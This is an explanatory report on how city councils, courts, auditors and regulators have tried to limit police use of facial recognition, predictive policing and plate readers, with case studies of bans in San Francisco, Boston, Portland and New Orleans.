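# How well democratic institutions have constrained police use of AI

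## Police AI tools and the institutions that can limit them

Police in many democracies use software to identify faces in security video, spot wanted people in crowds, trace cars across cities and forecast where burglaries will happen. British police scanned 4.6 million faces in public places in 2024 and ran 252,798 searches of stored photographs, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

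Police credit these tools with arrests they would otherwise have missed. The tools also lead officers to stop innocent people, and some keep records on people who are not suspected of anything. City councils, parliaments, courts, auditors and regulators have tried to set limits, often years after police began using a tool. Whether a limit works depends a good deal on how police use the tool, because a rule written for a camera van in a shopping street does little to limit a search that a detective runs at a desk.

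### From a face to a possible match

All police facial recognition software finds a face in an image and converts it into a template, a string of numbers that encodes the face's features. It then compares that template with others and calculates a similarity score for each pair. The score measures resemblance, but it is easily mistaken for the probability that the two pictures show the same person. Somebody then has to choose a match threshold, the score above which the software reports a possible match.

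In retrospective facial recognition, police compare a still image of an unknown person, usually from a shop camera, phone or doorbell, with a database of known faces. In Britain that is normally the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, tested the search software and explained that a search has two settings: how many of the top matches to return, and the threshold, which is the minimum similarity score for a match. The software returns a ranked list of candidates. If the list shows ten different people, at least nine are wrong, and all ten are wrong if the police have never photographed the person in the still.

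A trained operator reviews the list and passes any match that seems right to an investigating officer, according to *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a factsheet from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The match should then serve only as an investigative lead, which may direct an inquiry but should not justify an arrest by itself. In the United States, police need probable cause, the level of evidence the law requires for an arrest or a warrant, and they should find it in something other than the match.

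For live facial recognition, police draw up a watchlist of faces they want to find and point a camera at a street. The software turns each passing face into a template, compares it with the watchlist and alerts officers when a score is above the threshold. In London a trained operator monitors the feed, and the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) in a case about the practice. After an alert, an officer on the street decides whether to stop the person. Some forces also have a phone app that lets officers photograph someone during an encounter and check the picture against a database.

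British police carry out live facial recognition around marked vans with signs, so campaigners can watch the stops. A retrospective search of stored images leaves no trace outside the police station unless somebody logs it.

Raising the threshold for a facial recognition match reduces false alerts but makes the software miss more people. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the software recognised 94% of the test subjects who walked past the cameras and raised 48 false alerts at a setting of 45, while at 63 it recognised 83% and raised none. These figures apply only to that product. Other British systems score from 0 to 1, and some forces set them at 0.6, a little below the 0.64 that the laboratory recommends and the Home Office has adopted. Police can lower the setting without judicial oversight,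 according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, and they have a motive to do so. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully fought to keep a search system with a known bias against women, young people and ethnic minorities, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

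The Home Office responds to worries about error by saying that a person always decides what to do with a match. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, measured how well people judge matches. For each of four commercial algorithms, they selected pairs of different people whom the algorithm had scored as very alike, and sorted these false matches into three bands by the strictest threshold each would have passed. They showed these pairs, mixed with some genuine matches, to 801 untrained volunteers. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest, and failed to recognise a third of the genuine matches.

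The pattern makes sense because a strict threshold removes the false matches that are easy to spot and leaves the lookalikes. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped a man after the software matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Edakoth and colleagues present the weaker human check as an unintended consequence of strict settings, which is true for any single alert. Over a whole deployment, however, strict settings still let far fewer false matches through, because the strictest band corresponds to about a hundredth as many false matches as the loosest, and reviewers accept only two and a half times the share of them. Multiplying the software's error rate by a reviewer's average error rate would be a mistake, since the two are not independent.

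The volunteers' task was easier than a police officer's in some respects. They saw posed, well-lit photographs, had no time limit and did not know what the algorithm had concluded, whereas an officer who reviews an alert knows that the software has reported a match. Trained examiners would probably do better than the volunteers, as the researchers note.

### Why rare targets make false alerts common

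Even with a low error rate per face, most alerts can be wrong if few people in the crowd are wanted.

Suppose that a camera scans 100,000 faces, that 20 of them belong to people on the watchlist, and that the system finds 90% of those 20. It raises 18 correct alerts. If it also raises one false alert for every 10,000 other faces, that adds about 10, so about 10 of 28 alerts point at the wrong person. At one false alert per 1,000 faces, about 100 of 118 do. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real system. In general:

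share of alerts that are false = f × (N − W) / [f × (N − W) + h × W]

where N is the number of faces scanned, W the number of wanted people among them, h the share of wanted people whom the system finds, and f the false alert rate per face.

| Wanted people among 100,000 faces | False alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 18 | 10 | 36% |
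| 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 100 | 85% |
| 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 180 | 100 | 36% |

The bottom row shows the same software as the row above it, used in a place with ten times as many wanted people. A police force that puts its cameras where wanted people are likely to be will get a higher share of correct alerts than one using the same software to scan everybody everywhere. With 20 wanted people per 100,000 faces, most alerts are correct only if the false alert rate is below about 1 in 5,550.

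The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the national guidance for British forces, sets 1 in 1,000 as the false alert rate that forces should stay under in most scenarios. In the thin crowd of the example, 85% of the alerts from a system at that limit would be wrong. Real results from London look far better. According to POST, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts there in 2024–25 were correct. However, the College of Policing's *Terminology* defines a "true alert" as one where somebody has determined that the two images show the same person, and in practice the police decide this. Street results also don't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. To measure that, a force has to put its own staff or volunteers on a watchlist and send them past the camera. The public cannot always check the figures either. After a pilot in south London, the Metropolitan Police announced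 one false alert in almost half a million scans, but the force had not released its full evaluation, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

The National Physical Laboratory estimates that the false alert rate also rises in proportion to the length of the watchlist, so a list of 18,000 faces produces ten times as many false alerts as a list of 1,800. The College of Policing treats watchlist length as less important than crowd size, but by the laboratory's estimate the two matter equally. A legal cap on the watchlist therefore also limits false alerts.

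### Forecasts, plate readers, microphones and joined databases

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. The place-based kind draws on environmental criminology, the study of how crime clusters in particular places (National Academies, *Place-Based Predictive Policing*, 2025). Typically, this software uses records of past crimes to rank small areas of a map by expected crime, and commanders send patrols to the highest-ranked areas. Loux (2025) lists arrest data among the usual inputs. Arrests happen where officers already are, so a forecast based on them partly reproduces old patrol routes, and officers on the new patrols make more arrests in the same streets.

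Person-based software scores individuals, including likely victims as well as likely offenders, according to the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). Police can therefore use a high score to offer someone help or to watch them more closely. An influential 2013 guide from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, also counted software that points to a suspect in an unsolved case as prediction, but the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* describes this use as closer to an investigative aid. Forecasts are harder to check than matches because an alibi can expose a false match, but if no burglary happens in the predicted street, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have deterred the burglar.

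A licence-plate reader is a camera that photographs passing vehicles, converts each plate to text and stores it with the time and place. Police can check passing plates against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. They can also search the stored records weeks or months later to see where a particular car has been. Agencies often share these databases, so one search may include records from cities whose elected officials never agreed to it.

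Gunshot detection systems use microphones spread across a neighbourhood. A bang reaches each microphone at a slightly different time, and software uses the differences to calculate where it came from. An algorithm, backed up in some services by a human listener, then checks whether the sound was gunfire before police receive an alert. Fireworks and backfiring engines can sound similar. When officers find no victim, witness or cartridge case, they often cannot tell whether the alert was false or the shooter had left.

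Other platforms combine police databases so that an officer can search arrests, addresses, plate sightings and photographs from one screen. Some also flag people whose records match a pattern. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows that more data does not necessarily make such a flag more trustworthy. Suppose a system tracks 1,000 indicators, such as visits to certain places or certain payments, and every innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 indicators chosen in advance is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>. But if the system flags anyone who matches at least 15 of the 1,000, false alerts become common. An innocent person matches five indicators on average, and roughly one in 4,400 matches 15 or more. In a city of a million innocent people, that makes about 226 false alerts. If there are also 20 real targets and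 the system flags all of them, 92% of the alerts are still wrong. This is a mathematical result based on simplifying assumptions, not a measurement of any actual police platform, though according to the paper, correlations in real data would make the problem worse.

### Who can start a check, and what it can order

Legislators can ban a tool outright or forbid particular uses, and in some American cities voters can do so directly through a ballot measure. A ban requires only a majority, with no finding that police did anything wrong, and a later majority can repeal it. A surveillance ordinance is a milder local law that requires police to get approval from elected officials before they buy or use surveillance technology, and to report on its use afterwards. Council members can refuse, attach conditions or let a contract lapse, but the process starts only when the police ask. Courts act only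 when somebody raises a legal claim. That may be a defendant who disputes the evidence, a wrongly arrested person who wants damages, or a campaigner who seeks judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. A court can exclude evidence, award money or strike down a policy, but it will not usually say whether the tool is a good idea. In 2026, the High Court in London described itself as unconcerned with the merits of facial recognition.

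Auditors may act on a legislature's request or on their own initiative. They can collect documents and embarrass people, but as a rule they can only recommend changes. Regulators have more varied powers. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can investigate without waiting for a complaint and can order a force to change how it handles personal data. Scotland's biometrics commissioner, who oversees police use of faces, fingerprints and DNA, must publish a report on any failure to follow the official code and lay it before the Scottish Parliament (Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, 2025). National parliaments, and in Europe the EU, can bind every force at once and can create or abolish regulators. Britain had no statute specific to facial recognition as of April 2026 (Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, 2026), and the Home Office calls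 the existing oversight "fragmented".

### Four tests of a constraint

A council vote or court judgment can leave police practice unchanged. A limit counts as a constraint when someone made a rule, police obeyed it, their use of the tool changed, and the change lasted.

In a hypothetical town called Millbrook, the council forbids the police to run facial recognition searches or ask anyone else to run them. At the end of the year the chief reports no searches, but two detectives have been emailing stills to a friend in the county sheriff's office, who runs the searches and sends back names. The limit passes the first test but fails the second, and nobody on the council knows.

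If the council had forbidden only searches on the town's own software, the detectives would have obeyed the rule and still had the same names through a workaround, which means getting a restricted tool's results through another agency, a private body or a different product. The limit would then have failed the third test. A rule that only describes what police already do also fails it. No particular number of years settles the fourth test. A ban's survival through a change of council majority and one shocking local crime is stronger evidence than its age alone.

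None of this makes a constraint good policy. A rule that reliably stops police from finding a missing child passes all four tests.

### Breaches that nobody finds

Anyone can read an ordinance, so it is easy to check whether a rule exists. Checking whether police follow it is much harder, because outsiders learn of a breach only when a defence lawyer, journalist or auditor happens to find it. The number of known breaches therefore depends on how hard people have looked as well as on how police behave, and a force that keeps careful logs can easily look worse than one that keeps none.

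Many police agencies have had no effective controls on their use of AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen used facial recognition in criminal investigations, and all fourteen used systems owned outside the federal government. Only one knew which outside systems its staff were using, according to GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021). GAO told the other thirteen to start keeping track. In March 2026, nearly five years later, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the federal firearms bureau still had no tracking mechanism, because the Justice Department had put its own policy on hold. A later audit, GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), found that staff at six agencies ran about 60,000 searches before those agencies required any training. Customs and Border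 Protection did not know how much its staff used such services.

Police in Scotland ran 3,813 face searches of the national database in the year to March 2024. The *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies*, which the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner and the police inspectorate published in 2025, found that the force held "extraordinarily little data" on how the system performed, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish police hold almost no data on facial recognition use*. The force did not audit its searches or record how many led to an arrest, and the reviewers concluded that nobody could assess whether the system was reliable, effective or fair. Yet the commissioner's overall assessment for 2024–25 was that Police Scotland used biometric technologies in a "lawful, effective, and ethical manner". That assessment covers more than face searches, and he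 based it on the evidence available to him, but it shows that a finding of compliance can rest on very limited records.

Regulators depend on what police tell them. In its December 2025 *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) complained that it had learned only the week before of bias in the search algorithm behind the Police National Database, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the ICO audited five forces, found better compliance for live scanning than for retrospective searches, and asked for clearer records. The evidence is therefore thinnest for retrospective searches, which outsiders cannot watch.

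The third test would be difficult even with good logs. The obvious method is to compare the periods before and after a rule, but a force that kept no count beforehand has no baseline. The effect on crime is harder still to establish. If burglaries rise nationally in the year after one city gives up its forecasting software, the rise in that city is weak evidence that dropping the software caused it. Governments have done little to produce better evidence. In April 2026, Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, told Parliament that her department had not formally assessed how facial recognition cameras affect local crime rates (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, 2026).

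Comparing a city with similar cities helps somewhat in estimating a limit's effect, but cities that vote for limits differ from those that do not. The election that produces a ban may also bring a new police chief and a smaller budget, and either could reduce use of the tool without a ban. Sometimes a department has already decided that the software is too expensive or does not work, and the council's vote only makes that decision official.

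## City and state bans on facial recognition

In 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban police use of facial recognition. Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020, and more than 20 cities had bans by the end of 2021. How much these laws changed depends largely on whether they also stopped police from asking other agencies to run searches for them.

### What the laws forbid

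San Francisco's ordinance, *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (Board of Supervisors, 2019), made it unlawful for any city department to obtain, keep, access or use face recognition technology, or any information that came from it. It exempts federally regulated facilities at the airport and port, as well as the investigative work of the District Attorney and the Sheriff if they certify in writing that they need a particular technology. Boston's ban covers every city department and anyone acting for the city, including contractors and vendors, while Portland's covers the city's bureaus.

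City ordinances do not bind the state police, the FBI or a neighboring county's sheriff. Portland's council therefore told two of its offices to work with the transit agency, the county and the schools, so that residents would not "develop a false sense of security".

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, advises cities to ban their agencies from outsourcing facial recognition searches as well as running them. Boston's ban nearly allowed outsourcing. The first draft, Boston City Council's *Ordinance Banning Facial Recognition Technology in Boston* (2020), prohibited the city from obtaining information from a face surveillance system but let officials use evidence about a specific crime that such a system might have generated. A detective could have asked another agency to run a search and used the result as evidence. Seven weeks later, the council had narrowed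 the exception to exclude evidence generated "by or at the request of" the city or its officials. Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020) credits the language changes to Councillor Ricardo Arroyo and the EFF.

In December 2019, by contrast, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors narrowed the city's ban to face recognition on software or devices that the city issues. Departments may now own products with built-in face recognition that they cannot delete, as long as nobody uses it, which is sensible because city employees carry smartphones. But read literally, the narrower ban does not cover a search that a neighbouring police force runs on its own computers at a San Francisco department's request. Another subsection excuses a department that accidentally receives face recognition results only if it did not request them, a condition that would be pointless if requests were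 lawful. The better reading is that requests remain illegal, though a lawyer could argue otherwise.

The City of Portland's *Prohibit the acquisition and use of Face Recognition Technologies by City bureaus*, which the council passed in September 2020, bars bureaus from knowingly requesting, using or keeping face recognition results, directing an outsider to run a search for them, or knowingly letting an outsider use the technology on city property. A bureau that receives a result by accident must stop using it at once, write a report that names the source, and present it to the council at a public hearing within 60 days.

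| | San Francisco | Boston | Portland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking an outside agency for a search | Forbidden, on the better reading | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Using a result that nobody asked for | Allowed if the department logs it | Allowed as evidence about a specific crime | Forbidden once staff know where it came from |
| Disclosure of accidental results | Annual report | None required | Public hearing within 60 days |
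| Who can sue | Anyone, after 30 days' notice | Anyone, without notice | An injured person, after 30 days' notice |
| City pays a winning plaintiff's legal fees | Yes | Yes | No provision |
| Staff discipline in the text | None | Retraining, suspension or dismissal | None |

All three cities rely on private lawsuits for enforcement, and none offers damages. A winning plaintiff gets a court order requiring the city to obey its own law. San Francisco's supervisors appear to have removed a draft clause that would have made some knowing violations a misdemeanour. In San Francisco and Portland, the 30 days' notice gives the city time to correct the breach and avoid the suit, so a first offence has little consequence.

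The larger weakness is that people whom detectives identify through a forbidden request may never learn of it and so be unable to sue. Boston requires officials to delete unlawfully obtained face data and bars its use as evidence before any body under the city's jurisdiction, but criminal trials take place in state courts, which the city does not control.

Boston's ban also shows why it is hard to measure what these laws changed. The police commissioner testified before the vote, and the committee heard that his department did not use facial recognition because it was unreliable. If so, the ordinance stopped no existing practice, though it may have prevented a later one. The police were more worried about BriefCam, a program that searches and summarises video. They said their licence allowed them to switch off its face recognition, and they wanted to keep its other features. Such products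 make a ban harder to check, since changing one setting can be enough to allow a forbidden search.

### How many cities have a ban

Roughly 18 cities had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020, and five more did so in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. The article counts no new bans in 2022 or 2023, but it misses Anchorage, Alaska's largest city, which voted in 2023 for a near-total ban on government use, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*. Counts also differ on what qualifies as a ban. VICE's *Facial Recognition Is Racist. Why Aren't More Cities Banning It?* described the ban that Minneapolis passed unanimously in February 2021 as only the sixteenth.

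It is unclear how many city and state bans on facial recognition remain in force in December 2026. No official register exists, and counting the bans passed would give the wrong total because New Orleans, an early adopter, has since lifted its ban. Most of the laws date from 2019 to 2021. The campaign for a ban in Minneapolis grew out of the 2020 protests, when many residents feared that police were using the software to identify protesters.

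States have mostly passed narrower laws than cities have. Oregon forbids police to use face recognition on body camera footage, and California had a similar rule that expired at the start of 2023. Virginia went further and briefly barred local police from using the technology.

### Searches by other agencies

Some police departments decided early that a ban on their own use of facial recognition still let them use results obtained by others. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) found this interpretation in several places, including Northampton, Massachusetts. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that Northampton's law barred officers from spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and had no exceptions. The article also reported a concern that police may ignore a ban that covers information from outside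 agencies. A city that permits outside searches for this reason has given up most of what the ban was for, though the concern about police behaviour may be right.

In 2024 the Washington Post reported that police in Austin, Texas, had obtained the results of at least 13 face searches from a neighbouring force since the city's 2020 ban, and that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for such searches at least five times. San Francisco's police accepted that the requests broke the city's ordinance and said that the department had not authorised them. The city imposed no penalty, and the department declined to say whether it had disciplined anybody.

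Eighteen known searches in two large cities over several years is far fewer than police forces run when they use the technology freely, so the bans may well have cut use sharply even though officers broke them. But the total includes only searches that reporters or the departments made public.

More recently, the federal government has emerged as another possible source of facial recognition for local police. In June 2026, Anderson reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that a Department of Homeland Security document laid out plans to give local police the face recognition technology that federal immigration agents use. Boston's ordinance forbids officials to access any face surveillance system, and Portland's forbids bureaus to acquire one by any means, even for free. San Francisco's ban is the most vulnerable, because a federal app on a federal phone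 is arguably neither city-issued software nor a city-issued device.

### New Orleans: the ban and its reversal

New Orleans denied using facial recognition, banned it, then allowed it again under conditions that the city broke. In early November 2020 the city told the ACLU of Louisiana, in response to a records request, that the police department "does not employ facial recognition software". The department owned none, but The Lens, a local news site, revealed that month that police detectives were getting searches through the FBI and the Louisiana State Police. When the ACLU asked again, the city called the request too burdensome, then released some emails that showed an established procedure for sending pictures to the state.

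According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020), Superintendent Shaun Ferguson told the council, "I had no idea we even had access to this." If so, he was like the federal agencies that could not name the systems their own staff used. He and some council members asked for a delay so that the department could write a policy.

The council voted 6–1 for a ban instead, on 17 December 2020. Its clause on outside searches was stricter than Boston's, letting officials use a face recognition result only if the city had not produced it, requested it or known it was being made. The original draft, which Councilman Jason Williams had written with the campaign group Eye on Surveillance, would also have required approval and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system, but the council removed those requirements. This left no routine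 way to check compliance with the ban, apart from the data protection officer that each department using surveillance technology had to appoint.

New Orleans' ban lasted 19 months. In the two years to May 2022, homicide reports were 67% higher than in the previous two years, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022). Ferguson, backed by Mayor LaToya Cantrell, was calling for repeal, arguing that police needed technology to solve the cases. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2022) joined a coalition that urged the council to keep the ban, arguing that the tools had no demonstrated effect on crime. In July the council voted 4–2 to let police request face searches in investigations of violent crime, as Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022) reported. Cantrell welcomed the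 "force multiplying tool" in the City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022).

Two weeks later two of the dissenters, JP Morrell and Leslie Harris, joined Helena Moreno, who had missed the July vote, in proposing conditions. Their draft required a judge or magistrate to approve each request, and officers to swear that they had exhausted other ways of identifying the suspect. The judges of the criminal court objected that nobody had explained to them how the technology worked, and the council dropped the requirement for their approval. One resident asked why the council had approved a technology the judges did not understand.

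The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) describes the limits that remained. Police had to report to a council committee every quarter on how often they requested searches, about whom, and whether an arrest followed. They could not use the tool to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults. According to the department, requests went to the Louisiana Fusion Center, a data-sharing office at state police headquarters. The council also kept its ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, so police could search for a suspect after a crime but could not scan people on the street.

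### New Orleans: live alerts from a private network

In 2022, Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, added live facial recognition to the camera network of Project NOLA, a private nonprofit he founded in 2009. The network gathers video from about 5,000 cameras, mostly on homes, bars, churches and other private premises whose owners choose to take part. About 200 of the cameras now have facial recognition. When a face resembles one of roughly 250 people on the network's "hot lists", a computer voice alerts the staff, according to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025).

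For about two years the alerts also went to police officers' phones through an app. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025), summarising a Washington Post investigation of May 2025, calls the system probably the first live one of its kind in a major American city. The department had no contract with Project NOLA. Lagarde said he took names from press releases and public alerts by the police and other agencies, but he also told NPR that he tracks some people on his own initiative because they seem to be involved in serious crime. According to the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber, the staff have added people only because they appeared on social media as associates of a suspected gang member.

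The alerts broke the 2022 rule, which limited police to searches in particular investigations. *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras* (Wollenweber, 2025) reports that the department claimed to have no records of using facial recognition. The ACLU added that officers reportedly kept no record of the alerts and rarely mentioned them in their investigative reports, so council members would have learned nothing about them from the quarterly reports. Lagarde told NPR that a busy day brings hundreds of hits, which is a lot for a list of 250 people, but without a log nobody can tell how many are mistakes and how many are repeated sightings of the same person.

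Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick, who had since taken over the department, suspended the alerts in April 2025. She said she had concluded before the Post's story appeared that they might be illegal. Lagarde told Fox News that she had earlier assured him the alerts complied with policy, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. She reached her conclusion after about two years of use, and neither the quarterly reports nor the council had prompted it.

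Kirkpatrick then asked the council to change the law. Council members Oliver Thomas and Eugene Green proposed an ordinance to let the police or an outside operator monitor public places live and send alerts. Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program* reported that the draft forbade use of the data for immigration enforcement, though critics considered this a weak safeguard. After several postponements, Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew the proposal in August 2025. A campaign spokesperson told Axios (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025) that it needed more study, and mentioned a new state law on immigration enforcement. Kirkpatrick's preferred alternative, a city-run network, also stalled. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that no city ordinance could protect people if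 the state or federal government took over such a system.

The suspension had some effect, but how much is disputed. Project NOLA said police requests for its footage fell by nearly 80% after May 2025, when supervisors allegedly warned officers that they could face discipline, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy*. But Wollenweber obtained emails from November 2025 in which officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of people to find with the system. He also reported that his records requests turned up no order to stop. Stanley (2026), writing for the ACLU in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, describes these emails and acknowledges that there is no proof of use after that month, because the department has released no later records. Although the ACLU is campaigning against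 the system, the emails it describes are the police department's own records.

The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaints against the officers, reasoning that sending a request was not a "use" of facial recognition. Portland's ordinance would have ruled out that defence because it separately forbids requesting a search, using the technology and directing others to search.

Police can also receive facial recognition results without requesting them. Lagarde told NPR that his staff know whom the police want and send the police "unsolicited" tips when a camera finds one of these people. San Francisco's and Boston's ordinances both make exceptions for results that nobody requested, reasonably assuming that these turn up by chance. But a private network that looks for police suspects every day can supply such results regularly. Another part of San Francisco's code partly addresses this by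 requiring the supervisors' approval before a department agrees, even orally, to receive surveillance data regularly from an outside body. Portland has a simpler rule that requires its staff to stop using the result.

Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a city system would be because camera owners can unplug their cameras, but the people walking past have no such control. Kirkpatrick, who wants live facial recognition, made the same objection to running it privately, telling NPR that "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, compared the arrangement to a "shell game" that may let police get around legal limits on tracking people.

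Project NOLA cut off the police's remote access to its cameras in September 2025, after homicide footage was released to a television producer, and restored it in November. Live face alerts stayed off and the 2022 rule still applied, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*. The network continued to run searches for state and federal agencies, which city rules do not cover.

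City politics has since moved towards restraint. Moreno, who argued for the 2020 ban and co-sponsored the 2022 conditions, is now mayor. In February, the City of New Orleans (2026) announced an order that keeps local police out of immigration enforcement. In September, New Orleans became the latest city to refuse money from a $300 million federal programme for high-tech policing (Ludwig, *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police*, 2026). Neither the order nor the refusal settles what officers may accept from Project NOLA.

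### Repeal and its causes

In July 2022, about a year after approving a ban on local police use of facial recognition, Virginia replaced it with a law that permits use under certain conditions. Reuters attributed the reconsideration of bans in Virginia, California and New Orleans to rising crime and increased lobbying by the companies that sell the software. Police testimony connected the two, since a police chief describing unsolved murders is a more persuasive witness than a vendor. It is hard to say how much each cause mattered because all of them favored loosening the bans at the same time.

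San Francisco's Proposition E, which voters passed in March 2024, loosened the rules for other police surveillance technology but left the facial recognition ban in place, though it is often listed with these reversals. Previously the police needed the supervisors' approval before they could acquire or use a new tool. Under the amended San Francisco Administrative Code, they may start at once but must submit a policy within a year, and they may continue after that unless the supervisors pass an ordinance to reject the policy.

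That is a large concession to the police, which makes the ban's survival more impressive. Voters approved police demands for technology, yet the subsection on facial recognition still overrides the rest of the chapter. They did not vote on the ban separately, so the result is weak evidence of how popular it is.

### Do bans cost solved crimes?

The police have a serious argument against bans, because some crimes leave a clear picture of the offender and no other lead, and a ban stops detectives from using the one thing that might produce a name. Kirkpatrick told the council in 2025 that everybody had seen the benefit of an immediate alert. She cited the New Year's Day attack on Bourbon Street and the escape of ten inmates from the city's jail that May, when the technology helped to track one of them, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers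 amid privacy backlash*. *Face Value* (Schirm, 2025) also credits the network with helping police close major cases and prevent violence.

These examples support her less than they seem to. Project NOLA's cameras were already scanning the French Quarter before the New Year's attack and did not prevent it. A live system could be expected to prevent such an attack only if someone had already put the attacker on a watchlist. Searching the video afterwards is a different use, which the 2022 rule already allowed through the state. The jail escape came weeks after Kirkpatrick had suspended the alerts, which suggests that police could get the help they needed in an emergency despite the suspension.

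The homicide figures are also weak evidence against the ban. The 67% rise covers two years that began before the ban took effect at the end of 2020, and killings rose sharply across the United States in 2020, including in cities that had no ban. When the council lifted the ban, the ACLU of Louisiana, which opposed the change, said that both the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted to having no evidence that facial recognition would reduce violence. Critics of the 2025 proposal made the same complaint three years later, that nobody had independent evidence that the system worked.

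A ban on facial recognition prevents detectives from solving cases that they could have solved only with the software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a department runs 100 searches a year, that 30 lead to the right person, and that detectives would have identified 20 of those people anyway from witnesses, phone records or a tip. The ban then prevents ten identifications a year, or fewer if officers quietly get a neighbouring force to run the searches. Those ten could easily include a murderer. No city with a ban seems to have collected the real numbers. A council can reasonably accept this loss for the sake of privacy, but it should acknowledge the loss, and police overstate it when they count every match as a solved crime.

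### Bans that have lasted

Portland's ban has stood for more than six years. In 2026 the City of Portland still listed it, along with a separate law, *Title 34 Digital Justice* (2021), that forbids private businesses to use face recognition in places open to the public. The private ban also affects the police, because a Portland bar that scanned its customers' faces would be breaking the law, which makes a network like Project NOLA much harder to build.

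San Francisco's ban, though narrowed, has lasted even longer. Boston's ban joined those of five other Massachusetts municipalities, and the six together covered more than a million residents, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Boston becomes largest city on East Coast to ban face surveillance*. Milwaukee's police stopped using the technology in 2026 under their own directive rather than a city ban, but cases involving past searches are still in the courts, as Blake reported in *Despite MPD ban, facial recognition technology is still present* (2026).

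A ban is probably easiest to keep where the police lose least from it. Boston's police told the council that they had no use for the software, whereas detectives in New Orleans had a working system for requesting searches and a chief who campaigned to get it back. San Francisco fits this pattern less well, since its ban survived even though some officers wanted searches badly enough to break the law to get them.

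It is less clear whether Portland's bureaus have obeyed the ban. The ordinance gave each bureau 90 business days to check whether its staff used face recognition, and a public report had to follow, which is more than most cities required. After that first check, bureaus must report accidental results, but this depends on their noticing and disclosing them. The council meant the ban to last only until the city adopted a broader data and privacy policy that covered facial recognition.

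## Local approval, reporting and cancelled contracts

Besides banning a police tool, local elected officials can require their approval before police get it, review reports on how police use it, and stop paying for it. In American cities that have tried all three, approval has rarely stopped a purchase and the annual reports have seldom exposed a breach. Cancelling contracts has had much more effect. Over 2025 and 2026, hundreds of towns and counties gave up their licence-plate readers, many within weeks of one another.

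### How a surveillance ordinance works

The ACLU launched a national campaign for surveillance ordinances in 2016. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first that year, and roughly two dozen cities and counties have followed.

The details vary, but the process is much the same everywhere. The law defines surveillance technology broadly, usually as any device or software that collects or analyses information about identifiable people, so that police cannot avoid the law by renaming a product. A department that wants such a tool must first write an impact report and a use policy. The report describes what the tool does, what it costs and how it might harm people's rights. The policy sets out who may use the tool and for what, how long the data is kept and which outside agencies may see it. The council publishes both documents, holds a hearing and votes. If it approves the tool, the policy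 binds the department, which must then report each year on how often it used the tool, what resulted, who received the data and whether anyone broke the policy. The council can then renew the approval, change its conditions or end it.

A good ordinance applies whenever police acquire or use a tool, whether or not they pay for it. In Milwaukee, a company offered the police face recognition in exchange for booking photographs. In Texas, a state agency paid for many local forces' plate readers. A council that looks only at the police budget would miss the Milwaukee deal and might barely notice the Texas plate readers.

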